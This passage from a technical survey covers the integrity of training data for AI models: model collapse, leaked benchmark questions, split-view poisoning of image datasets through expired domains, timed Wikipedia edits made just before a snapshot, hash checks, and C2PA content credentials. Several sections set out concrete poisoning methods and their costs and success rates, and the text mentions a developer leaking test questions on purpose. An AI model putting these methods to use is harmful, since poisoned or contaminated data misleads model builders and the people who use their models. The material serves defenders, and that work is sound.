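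Later proofs have strengthened the reassuring result. For linear regression, *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that accumulation prevents runaway error in practically every run, whereas the earlier proof covered only the average. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the result to a broad class of statistical models. Under standard assumptions, these models avoid collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero, provided that each generation's sample is large enough. The required sample size grows only slowly with the number of generations. The same paper also constructs artificial cases that break these assumptions, where collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly.

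*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) analyzes repeated estimates of a normal distribution's variance. Each estimate keeps a fraction λ of the previous error and adds new sampling error. When λ is 1, the errors accumulate. If a tenth of every sample were real, λ would be roughly 0.9, and only about 12% of the original error would remain after 20 generations.

The prediction that chatbot text on the web will make future models useless looks wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) came to that view in *Position* after reviewing 28 papers, which used eight different definitions of model collapse. Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph, in which error doubled and then levelled off, showed collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose some rare material, but say nobody knows how much or how fast. They also point out that developers may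 train on only a selection of the accumulated data. Error seems to level off in that case too, but nobody had proved that it must when they wrote the paper.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is harder to dismiss, because it concerns a mixture of real and synthetic data and needs only one generation. In its experiments with a linear model, even a little low-quality synthetic data stopped the error from falling as it should when the dataset grew. This is compatible with the results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose synthetic data contained fresh random noise in every generation, which partly averages out. The synthetic answers in *Strong Model Collapse* instead follow a wrong rule, so adding more of them doesn't correct the error. The harm depends on how wrong the rule is and disappears as the synthetic data approaches perfect quality.

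### Why "machine-generated" is a poor proxy for "low quality"

Developers' practice suggests that they don't regard synthetic data as harmful in itself. The Olmo 3 team deliberately added a lot of it, and Dolezal and colleagues note that the later stages of training mostly use newly generated data. Developers who generate their own data can choose the model and the instructions, and can check worked answers before using them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, recommends keeping real human text in the mixture and warns that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a method from educational testing to track which skills a model has mastered as its synthetic training data accumulates, because an overall score can hide the loss of individual skills.

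On the open web, the label "machine-generated" covers very different pages. It includes both a beekeeper's account of twenty years of experience, written in her second language with grammar corrected by a chatbot, and the output of a site that publishes a thousand unread articles a day. It excludes content-farm articles written by people.

Dolezal and colleagues had people check claims from the websites they sampled and found no significant correlation between the share of machine-written text in a month and the share of false claims. This is weak evidence, since 50 people checked five articles each, or fewer than eight articles for each of the 33 months. Still, it does not support the idea that a builder could remove falsehoods by removing machine-written pages.

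The machine-written pages were less varied. By a standard measure of similarity in meaning, they resembled one another 33% more than human-written pages did, and their tone was about twice as positive. A builder can't see this problem by checking pages one at a time. A hundred chatbot articles on winter feeding might all be accurate and well written, yet together teach a model little more than one of them would. This is a reason to limit the proportion of such text. Watermarks and other marks could help, but only for the pages that carry them.

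Removing everything a classifier flags also removes human writing. With the open Pangram model, a builder would lose more than a quarter of the bilingual pages that people wrote. Another position paper, *Position* (2026), argues that communities with little text online are especially exposed. Generated text can more easily swamp the small amount they have, and filtering may remove the authentic part if the classifier mistakes uncommon usage for machine writing. Better classifiers would reduce this loss. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, a newer commercial version from Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages. However, the company charges by the word, and the team decided that running it on their full sample would cost too much.

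None of this research gives a safe percentage. The most practical approach is probably to train small models on different proportions and compare them, as the Olmo 3 team did to choose its mixture of topics. The comparison should include rare subjects and smaller languages, because performance on those could fall while the average score stays the same.

### Leaked test questions

Leaked test questions can make a weaker model outscore a better one. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the benchmark has leaked into its training data with the answers. If it gets 95% of the leaked questions right, it will score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95, or 67%, and rank above a model that scores 65% without having seen any of the questions.

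*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a recent search for such leaks. The team looked for runs of eight words or word fragments that a training document shared with a question from any of 208 benchmarks, then checked how far each match continued. The worst-affected part of the data was a set of worked reasoning examples for fine-tuning, where 0.026% of documents matched. Even that low rate would mean 260 matching documents in a set of a million, which could matter because some benchmarks have only a few hundred questions. Synthetic data was one possible route for the leaks, because developers sometimes generate exercises from benchmark problems.

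The team removed the matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so anyone who tests these models on the other 190 should account for any matches left in the training data. The method also can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

Quality filters can make a small leak of test questions worse. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, tested how four filters rank benchmark questions hidden among ordinary web documents. Some ranked them near the top, presumably because a clear question with a correct answer looks like good educational writing. If a builder keeps only the top-ranked 5% of documents and a leaked question is among them, the question becomes about 20 times as common in the training data. Repeating the top-ranked pages, as the Olmo 3 team did, would make it more common still.

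Training data can share a phrase with a test without containing the answer. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), researchers tested whether leaks explained why one way of selecting training data gave better scores. They searched 630 million rows of text for runs of 13 words or word fragments that also appeared in the tests, and removed the 0.13% of rows that matched. They then trained new models from scratch and also recalculated the scores without the affected questions, and the advantage remained. For three of the benchmarks with the most overlap, the matches were mainly in background passages that the questions quoted, not in the answers.

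A developer who discovers after training that test questions leaked can leave out the affected questions or write new ones, then recalculate the score. This takes much less work than retraining, so leaks are easier to repair than poisoning.

Benchmark developers can make their files easier to exclude by adding a canary string, a unique marker that would never occur in ordinary text. A corpus builder searches for the exact string and drops every document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, it almost certainly trained on a document containing the string. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes such strings.

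Canary strings work only if everyone who handles the questions cooperates. A teacher who copies questions into a worksheet, or a blogger who explains a solution, will probably leave the string behind. Builders have to know about the string and search for it before text extraction or rewriting removes it. The method also fails against a developer who leaks the test on purpose to raise the score, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out. Such a developer can delete the string, but a watermark in the wording of the questions, which *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes, would be harder to remove.

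## Checking that downloaded files match what was listed

Choosing good sources doesn't help if the files change between the review and the download. This is mainly a problem for image datasets, because many, like CommonPool, are only lists of links and captions.

One reason for this arrangement is size. The largest version of CommonPool takes up 3 terabytes as a list and 450 terabytes as images, according to DataComp, the project that produced it. Copyright and privacy are also reasons, since a curator who publishes only links doesn't distribute copies of other people's photographs. LAION (2024), a German non-profit that compiled several of the largest lists, states that it has never distributed images itself.

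The images behind the links can change, so two trainers who download from the same list a year apart may get different images, and both sets may differ from what the curator saw. Text corpora built from Common Crawl mostly avoid this problem because the archive stores the page itself, not just its address.

### Buying the addresses in a dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how cheaply an attacker could exploit the gap. Domain registrations expire, so if the beekeeper stops paying for hers, the seller of the mite remedy can register the domain and serve any picture from the old addresses. The seller can't change the captions, which are fixed in the dataset's list, but can read them before deciding which domains to buy. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning.

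The team looked up every domain in ten image datasets four times, from two data centres on each of two dates in 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked them by images per dollar. For at most $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images.

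Older lists were easier targets. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, but only 0.29% of those in LAION's main English list from 2022. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because the curators had spent nearly a year collecting the links and some domains had lapsed in that time.

This attack only affects people who download the images after an attacker buys the domain. To find out how many people still download them, the team bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests for a year, answering each with a "not found" error. CC3M, a list of 3.3 million captioned images from 2018, still had at least 29 downloads a month. Across all the datasets, the team could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

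They also tested whether so few images would matter, using altered local copies of LAION-400M. To make a model label an unrelated photo as an apple, for example, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions mentioned apples with that photo. This worked for 60% of the targets they tried. A similar attack, which made a safety filter reject a harmless picture, worked for 90%. Each target required altering only 0.00025% of the dataset.

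Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done this in practice. They searched for domains that had both a new owner and changed images, and found one in CC3M. It belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with altered images.

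### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The same paper describes an attack that requires only brief control of a page. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time will probably be gone before anyone collects the article. But Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl the live site and publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. A bad edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site ten minutes later.

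In 2022, the English Wikipedia took snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, which took nearly a day, and Wikimedia published the start time. An attacker could therefore estimate when a program would copy a given article:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

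If a program copied the article on varroa mites 5 hours and 20 minutes into the last snapshot, it would probably copy it at about the same point in the next one. These predictions were mostly correct to within half an hour. The true copying times were uncertain by about as much, so the team assumed that an attacker could predict them to within an hour. About 32% of the reversions in their data took longer than an hour.

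An attacker has to edit late enough to avoid a reversion but early enough to be included in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits would make it in with the best timing. This is the source of the figure that Souly and colleagues cite, though it counts articles, not tokens. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median rate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%, partly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots.

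The team made no edits themselves and inferred reversion times from comments in the edit history. Nobody could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, since the site limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers. But someone selling a mite remedy needs only a handful of articles and can try again at every snapshot.

### What the maintainers changed

Only two of the original ten datasets came with image hashes, and most of the popular scripts for downloading those two didn't check them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six more datasets added hashes, including CC3M and LAION's lists. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

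According to its PyPI page, the program *img2dataset* computes a SHA-256 hash of every image by default but compares it with the published hash only if the user asks. The page suggests the comparison for people who want to be "extra safe", and warns that some of the rejected images are still good.

Reviewers at a leading security conference objected that the image attack works only on datasets that lack hashes, a standard protection. The authors replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked hashes, and that three more had appeared without them since the paper's first release. *DataComp* (2023), however, includes a SHA-256 hash for each image in its CommonPool list and describes this as a safeguard against data poisoning.

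Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the snapshot problem, for which Carlini and colleagues had proposed two remedies. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a single bad edit, assuming that editors take 2.5 hours to catch it. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits undone in time from 50% to 90%. Accepting only trusted editors' changes would prevent an attacker from using the wait to delete good material.

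### A procedure for the corpus builder

1. Save a copy of each file when reviewing it, and compute its SHA-256 hash before resizing or converting anything. Store the hash with the address, the caption and the date.
2. Record the exact version of every list or snapshot.
3. After each later download, compute the hash of the raw file again and compare.
4. Use the files that match. Quarantine those that don't, and log dead links separately.
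5. Check the stored files once more before training.

The hashes need protection too, ideally through a signed manifest for the whole dataset.

The last step guards against changes on the builder's own disks. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack on stored training images, recommends keeping a clean reference copy and comparing hashes against it. It also advises against the older MD5 method, saying an attacker might be able to adjust a poisoned file until its hash matches the original's. The known weakness is narrower, since it lets people make two files with the same MD5 hash only if they create both. Someone who buys the beekeeper's old domain therefore can't match the hash of her photograph. But someone who owned the site from the start could make a harmless picture and a poisoned one with the same hash, show the curator the first, and later swap in the second.

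Hash checks also catch ordinary accidents. *Theia* (2026) downloaded 100,000 pictures from a list of disaster photographs and had to guard against partial downloads and error pages saved as images. When a link failed permanently, its program downloaded a replacement from the list. A dataset builder who does this should check each replacement against its own hash.

If anyone can edit a source, dataset builders can add their own delay before using its content. For *Public Domain 12M*, Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) listed images from Wikimedia Commons and the nature-observation site iNaturalist, then waited two weeks before downloading them to give moderators time to remove bad uploads. With Wikipedia, a builder could hold a snapshot for a week, then use the public edit history to drop anything editors have since reverted. Neither delay helps much with articles that few people watch,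 or with edits that look reasonable to a human reader.

### What strict checking would discard

An image will no longer match its listed hash if the host compresses it to save bandwidth or the owner replaces it with a sharper version. Carlini and colleagues measured this effect on CC3M by comparing copies saved in 2018 with a new download in 2023.

| CC3M images | Number | Share of the original list |
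|---|---|---|
| Listed in 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Online with the same hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

Strict checking would therefore discard 62% of the pictures still available after five years. A builder who downloads soon after the list comes out should lose less, but it's hard to say how much less. In LAION-400M, the team counted 175 million changed images five months after release, or 43% of the list, but only 8 million more after another four months. They compared numerical summaries of the pictures, not file hashes, and the sharp slowdown suggests that much of the first figure came from differences in how people had processed the copies.

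The losses probably aren't random either. Large platforms routinely recompress images, while a small personal site may leave a file unchanged for years. Strict checking would then favour the sites whose domains are most likely to lapse, although the hash would still reveal a swapped image.

Dead links reduce the dataset whether or not the builder checks hashes. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that every CommonPool link worked when the curators compiled the list. By 2024, fewer than 90% of the CommonPool images needed for *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) could be downloaded.

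*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawl of DataComp links up to April 2026 that failed to fetch 24% of the 372 million it tried. Most of these failures are harmless, since the trainer gets no picture. The worrying ones are the nearly 11 million links (2.9% of those tried) whose domain the crawler couldn't find. Some of those domains may be for sale, but a failed lookup can also be a temporary fault.

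### Exact and perceptual hashes

A builder who needs to keep more of the images might use perceptual hashes, which tolerate resizing. With them, the builder could keep many of the 1.8 million altered CC3M images and still detect when a picture of a beehive had been replaced by an advertisement. COYO-700M includes a perceptual hash for each image.

An attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, which nobody knows how to do with SHA-256. Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

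Perceptual hashes are more useful for sorting quarantined files. When Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M for hijacked domains, exact hashes raised two false alarms that a visual comparison of the pictures did not. In both cases, the owners had briefly let their domain registrations lapse and had re-encoded their images. A builder could reject any picture that looks different, and readmit one that looks the same if the domain's registration is older than the list. This still leaves a risk from hacked sites and from owners who were malicious all along, so a cautious builder would readmit only what the corpus needs.

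### What public collections provide

The simplest way to avoid a mismatch between listed and downloaded files is to distribute the files themselves, if the law allows it. Meyer and colleagues could do this for the 12.4 million images in PD12M because all of them are in the public domain or carry an equivalent licence. The dataset is about a thousandth of the size of CommonPool.

Hosted files can still change. When a user flags an image in Spawning's *PD12M*, the maintainers hide it, review it, and restore it or substitute a similar one. According to Amazon's registry entry for the dataset, the data will also change as people find infringing works. So "trained on PD12M" doesn't identify the training data unless the builder also names a version. On Hugging Face, every revision of the PD12M repository has an identifier that a download script can request. But the identifier covers only files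 in the repository, not images stored elsewhere.

| Collection | What it provides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool | Links, with a SHA-256 hash for each image | The link is dead, or the host has recompressed the image |
| LAION's 2024 re-release | 5.5 billion links, with MD5 image hashes from 2023 | Somebody changed the image before LAION hashed it |
| Common Crawl | The saved pages, with a SHA-1 hash for each | The page was already bad when the crawler saved it |
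| Wikipedia snapshots | The article text, with hashes of the snapshot files | The snapshot caught a bad edit |
| PD12M | The images, and a list with a version history | The builder didn't record the version |

LAION's hashes date from about half a year after it assembled the original list in the summer of 2022. Unless LAION computed them from copies it had saved in 2022, the hash for any picture that somebody swapped in between would match the replacement rather than the original.

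In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse images, which LAION's filters had missed. LAION compared the same hashes with those that child-protection organisations keep of known images, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. Until then, a trainer who checked every hash would have accepted those images, because they were the same files that LAION had hashed. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied would also pass a hash check, because the crawler saves them with the rest of the page. Checking hashes can reveal content that was bad from the start only after someone has identified it by other means, and then only in exact copies.

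## Reading content credentials on media and documents

A content credential can cover a photo's history from the moment it was taken, because a camera can sign its own pictures, while a hash in a dataset's list only covers the time since the curator recorded it. Someone building a dataset can use the credential to read what a device or program recorded about the picture and check whether anyone has altered that record since.

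### What the signer signs

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the technical specification for the format, uses the word manifest for a single credential. Suppose the beekeeper photographs a hive with a phone that supports the format. The phone builds the manifest in steps:

1. It writes a set of assertions, which are separate statements about the picture. One may name the camera, another may hold a thumbnail, and an actions assertion records that the phone created the picture.
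2. It hashes the picture and stores the hash in an assertion of its own, which C2PA calls the hard binding.
3. It hashes every assertion and lists these hashes in a claim.
4. It signs the claim and attaches its certificate.
5. It can also send the signature to a time-stamping service, which signs it again with the current time.

Anyone who changes a pixel would have to change the hash in the assertion to match. That would change the assertion's own hash, which would change the claim and break the signature.

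The manifest usually sits inside the picture file, so the phone can't hash the finished file before the manifest exists. The hard binding therefore lists byte ranges to leave out of the hash. In one of the specification's examples, the excluded range starts at byte 9,960 and runs for 4,213 bytes. The phone may leave out other ranges, such as the location data, so that the owner can remove them later without invalidating the credential.

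When the beekeeper opens the photograph in an editing program, the program keeps the phone's manifest and adds a new one. The new manifest lists the original photograph as an ingredient and records each edit as an action. An ingredient can be the file she started from (parentOf), something she placed in the picture (componentOf), or something she gave an AI model, such as a prompt or a reference image (inputTo).

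When a photograph taken on a phone is later edited, only the newest manifest, called the active manifest, describes the current file. The hash in the phone's manifest belongs to the unedited photograph, which the dataset builder doesn't have. The specification requires the editing program to validate the original when opening it and to store the result. The builder can confirm that the phone signed its manifest, but has to rely on the editing program's check that the manifest matched the original photograph.

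No credential covers the alt text on the web page, because that text is not in the file. An attacker could give a properly signed photograph false alt text, and the photograph would still pass every check. This matters a lot for image datasets, because a model trained on them learns from the picture and the text together.

### Checking one photograph

Suppose the beekeeper used an AI tool in the editing program to remove a tree from behind the hive, then put the result on her site. A builder runs the file through a validator, a program that checks credentials:

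1. The validator looks for manifests inside the file. If there are none, it can look for a separate file with the same name and the ending .c2pa, or for an address in the web server's response. A builder who saved only the picture has lost both of these.
2. It takes the last manifest as the active one and finds the claim.
3. It looks for a valid time-stamp, then tries to connect the certificate to an issuer on its trust list.
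4. It checks the signature, and whether the certificate was in date at the time of signing.
5. It may check whether the issuer has since revoked (cancelled) the certificate.
6. It compares each assertion with its hash in the claim and checks the ingredients, including the phone's manifest.
7. It hashes the picture, leaves out the listed ranges, and compares the result with the hard binding.

If every check passes, the validator reports a success code for each one. The specification sorts manifests into three levels. A well-formed manifest follows the format's rules. A valid manifest also has a good signature from a certificate that was in date and, as far as the validator can determine, not revoked. A trusted manifest also has a certificate that leads back to an accepted issuer.

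These levels describe only the manifest. If the beekeeper's web host had compressed the photograph, the last check would fail, but the manifest could still count as trusted. A filter that read only the manifest's level would accept both the compressed photograph and an unrelated picture with the same manifest attached, so the builder needs both a trusted manifest and a file that matches it.

### Reading the source type

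The main machine-readable sign of AI involvement is a field called digitalSourceType, according to C2PA's July 2026 white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content*. The field's values come from a vocabulary maintained by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

| Value | Meaning | What a filter can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model created the whole file | Synthetic, if the value is on the action that created the file |
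| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Somebody used generative AI to add to, correct or enhance the file | Partly synthetic |
| compositeSynthetic | The file combines several elements, and generative AI made at least one | Partly synthetic |
| humanEdits | A person made this edit | Nothing yet; the filter must check what the person edited |
| No value | The signer gave no source type | Unknown |

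The vocabulary also covers pictures captured by a device, as C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) explains.

A filter that reads the field only in the active manifest would misclassify one of the white paper's examples, in which a person edits an AI-generated picture. The active manifest records that someone opened a file and made a human edit. The AI origin appears only in the ingredient, so the filter would classify the picture as human work.

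A filter can also make the opposite mistake. In another of the white paper's examples, a program enhances an existing picture with AI and labels that single action trainedAlgorithmicMedia. A filter that treated this value as proof that the whole picture was generated would mislabel it. The full value is a web address that begins with http in most of the examples and https in one, so the filter should compare only the last part of the address.

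A better filter starts at the active manifest and follows the parentOf and componentOf ingredients back as far as they go. It ignores inputTo ingredients, which influenced the picture but aren't part of it. It can then sort the picture into one of four groups:

- **Synthetic:** the history begins with a created action marked trainedAlgorithmicMedia.
- **Partly synthetic:** an AI value appears anywhere else in the history.
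- **No AI declared:** the history goes back to a camera, with no AI value on the way.
- **Unknown:** the history ends at a file with no credential and no source type.

The beekeeper's photograph would count as partly synthetic. Her editing program could also have recorded where it used AI. The white paper gives a similar example, in which AI removed a tree from a picture and the affected area is marked as a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels. That is about 1.3% of a 12-megapixel photograph. A builder might reasonably keep such a photograph as a picture of a hive, but would probably reject it if the rectangle covered the hive. Signers don't have to record the area. When they give it in pixels, the measurements refer to the full-size file, so a builder who shrinks the picture has to shrink the rectangle too.

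A newer, optional assertion can name the model and describe how much a person was involved. A builder could use it to limit how many pictures come from any one generator, or to exclude output from their own earlier models. C2PA also lets programs store the prompt, but warns that prompts can contain personal information, which is a risk for builders who want to reuse them as captions.

### Credentials in plain text

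The current version of the specification is 2.4, from April 2026. Version 2.3, from December 2025, was the first to support plain text. Before that, only text in a document format such as PDF, EPUB or an office file could carry a credential.

The method for plain text relies on variation selectors, invisible characters that normally specify which form of the preceding character to display. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so a program can write a manifest into the text as a string of invisible characters. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) brought the scheme to the attention of the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard but did not recommend any action.

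Version 2.4 supports two more methods, according to the software package *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. One puts the manifest in a comment block, as in program code, and the other puts it in the HTML of a web page. The invisible characters are a last resort for text that can't use either method, according to the documentation for another package, *c2pa_unstructured_text*. Their advantage is that they survive copy and paste.

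None of this helps a builder who starts from extracted text, which has lost any manifest in the page's code. A manifest encoded in invisible characters might survive extraction, but the text would no longer match the hash if the extraction program removed a menu or joined two paragraphs. The specification also treats more than one invisible manifest in a text as an error, so a forum page that quotes two signed posts would fail even if both posts were intact.

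The builder should therefore check the saved page before extraction, record the result, and delete the invisible characters. Otherwise those characters will end up in the training data. A manifest of 4,213 bytes would add more than 4,000 characters of meaningless text to a post that might be only a few sentences long.

### Certificates, the trust list and old files

A trusted credential usually identifies a product rather than a person. Since version 2.0 (January 2024), C2PA has kept its own trust list of issuers that give certificates to hardware and software. The signer of the beekeeper's photograph is therefore her editing program. Validators can load other lists, so a builder could add one for news publishers or a few photo agencies.

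Companies get their products accepted through C2PA's conformance programme, which also covers a separate trust list for time-stamping services. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes the programme as a way to make sure that products behave consistently, and mentions a public directory of those that have passed. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) object in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the source code or tests what the product does. A builder can reasonably take a listing to mean that a known company is responsible for the product, but not that the product is secure.

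Before C2PA had its own trust list, validators relied on an interim one, which was frozen on 1 January 2026 and has accepted no new signers since. Many older pictures have certificates covered only by the interim list. A builder who loads just the current list will see their signers as unknown, although the pictures haven't changed. Loading both lists solves this. A cautious builder could accept the interim list only for signatures time-stamped before the freeze, since the specification allows a start and an end date for each entry on a validator's list.

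Old files can also fail validation because certificates expire. A trusted time-stamp lets a validator confirm years later that the certificate had not expired when the signer used it. Without a time-stamp, the validator has to check the certificate against the current date. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State. The image passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

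This is a good reason for someone checking millions of files to run the check once, soon after download, and to record the full set of result codes rather than just a pass or fail. The same record should include the date, the specification version and the trust lists. Then a later failure can't erase the record of an earlier pass, and they can search for every file from a particular signer if something goes wrong.

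Revocation is an exception, because the builder needs to know the certificate's current status. A signer can attach the issuer's confirmation that the certificate was good on the day of signing, but it won't cover problems discovered later. The builder has to check with the issuer, ideally once per certificate rather than once per file, and check again before training.

### What goes wrong, and what the validator reports

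| What happened | What the validator reports |
|---|---|
| A web host compressed the picture, or a forger replaced it | The file doesn't match its hash |
| The issuer isn't on any list the builder loaded | Untrusted certificate |
| The certificate expired, and there is no usable time-stamp | Signature outside the certificate's dates |
| The issuer revoked the certificate | Revoked, but only if the validator checks |
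| Somebody changed bytes that the signer had left out of the hash | A match, with a note that the hash leaves out extra ranges |
| Somebody replaced the time-stamp | No problem |
| The signer gave a false source type | No problem |
| A website removed the credential | No credential |

The most common failures probably have innocent causes. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on a crawl, mostly of news sites, that had found 15 signed images by July 2026. Thirteen passed, one had an expired certificate, and one had changed since signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network compresses images. Six of the 15 came from OpenAI, so even on news sites a credential often marks a picture as synthetic.

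In 2025, Adam Horshack demonstrated that a trusted product, the Nikon Z6 III camera, could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate that November. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues tested such an image with two validators that had passed the conformance programme. Adobe's validator reported that the signature was valid and Verifieddit reported that it was invalid, but neither indicated that the certificate had been revoked.

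Even a validator that checks for revocation may miss some pictures of this kind. Under the specification, the certificate only has to have been valid at the time of signing, so a fake time-stamped before the revocation can still pass. After an incident like this, a builder should treat everything signed with the affected certificates as unsigned, whatever its date. Some genuine photographs will then count as unsigned too, but the builder can still admit them on the same terms as any other unsigned picture.

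The same study is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, according to its authors, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme, and used formal methods to analyse the protocols mathematically. They conclude that C2PA doesn't yet provide the guarantees needed for reliable use.

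Two of the five goals tested in the study are C2PA's own, which are that a validator should detect any change to the credential and any change to the protected part of the file. According to the study, any such system also needs validators to agree with one another, agree with the signer about the time-stamp, and detect a change anywhere in the file. The study finds that C2PA fails all five goals, mainly because validators don't have to check for revocation. Someone with a stolen key can therefore sign anything, which defeats every other protection.

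These findings vary in importance for a corpus builder. Disagreement between validators is a serious problem for a newspaper whose readers use different tools, but a builder can choose one validator, fix its version and turn on revocation checks. The unprotected ranges matter only if the builder uses the data in them. In the study's example, the team changed the recorded location of a Google Pixel 10 Pro photograph without affecting the validation result. The pixels were still protected, but a model trained on the photograph to recognise places could have learned the wrong location.

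Replaced time-stamps are harder to deal with, because nothing in the signed data refers to the original stamp. An honest time-stamping service always gives the current time, so a replacement should make a picture look newer. If so, a builder who wants photographs from before the spread of image generators might lose some genuine ones but shouldn't admit many fakes. The creation date inside the credential is weaker evidence, since it is only what the signer entered.

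C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes they suggested, but that version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Filtering training data to reduce contamination can tolerate more mistakes than these uses, because a few among millions of pictures do little harm. Mistakes matter more if the builder relies on credentials to keep out an attacker who needs only a few hundred samples.

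### When the credential and a watermark disagree

A signer can also leave out that AI made a picture. Programs have to give a source type when they create a file, but an editing program that opens a picture with no credential may be unable to determine its origin. The validator then reports the ingredient's origin as unknown, which doesn't count as a failure.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a picture also has a watermark. They generated 500 images, added an invisible watermark from Meta to each, and signed two sets of copies. The credentials recorded the AI origin on one set and only an edit in a photo program on the other. Both sets passed the cryptographic checks, and the detector found the watermark in every image.

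They then uploaded one of the images to the public Content Credentials Verify website. The site described the image as AI-generated when it carried the honest credential, but as edited by a person, with no mention of AI, when it carried the other. It did warn that it didn't recognise the issuer, because the team had made their own certificate, but a certificate from an accepted issuer would have removed that warning. The site doesn't check for watermarks, and the team knew of no system in use that compares them with credentials.

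If a valid credential doesn't mention AI but the detector finds an AI watermark, something is wrong. This rule correctly sorted all 3,500 images in the experiment, including copies that the team had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

The perfect score is better evidence that the logic is sound than that the rule would perform well on real data. The team used one strong watermark and knew which pattern to look for. They tested no real photographs, and only 500 images without a watermark, so the results can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a collection of 100 million photographs would produce 600,000 false contradictions. The rule also depends on the watermark surviving, because otherwise the misleading credential is the only evidence left.

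A contradiction can arise without anyone lying. A picture might lose its original credential on one website, then gain a new one when somebody downloads it, adjusts the colours and saves it. The mite remedy seller could use the same gap on purpose. The two cases look identical in a single file, but a builder who counts contradictions by signer may be able to tell a careless editing program from a dishonest account.

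### What to do with each outcome

A corpus builder should generally trust a credential that records AI involvement more than one that points to a camera or a human editor, because few people gain anything by labelling a real photograph as synthetic. Someone could re-sign copies of a rival's pictures that way to get them excluded from a corpus, but the builder would lose only those copies. A false claim of human origin does more damage because it lets in synthetic material that the builder wanted to exclude.

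| Outcome | Labelling the picture | Trusting the source |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and trusted | Use the source types from the whole history | Record the signer and run the usual content checks; give extra weight only to signers the builder has chosen |
| Valid, unknown signer | Accept an AI label, but not a claim of human or camera origin | Treat as unsigned |
| Invalid | Keep an AI label if the signature is good and only the file's hash fails | Treat as unsigned; set aside if the certificate is revoked |
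| Contradictory | Label as AI-generated | Treat as unsigned, and count the case against the signer |
| Absent | Leave unlabelled | Treat as unsigned |

IPTC lists unknown signers separately from failures and notes that they often turn out to be legitimate companies. A builder who sees the same unknown signer on thousands of files can investigate it once and then add it to a private list.

When a file doesn't match its hash, the builder can compare it with the thumbnail in the manifest, a small copy of the picture as it looked at signing, which the signature protects. If the two look alike, the host probably compressed the picture, and an AI label in the manifest very likely still applies. If they show different things, somebody has replaced the picture or attached the wrong manifest, and the builder should ignore the label. An attacker could still make changes too small to show in the thumbnail,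 so this comparison is good enough for labelling but not for deciding whom to trust.

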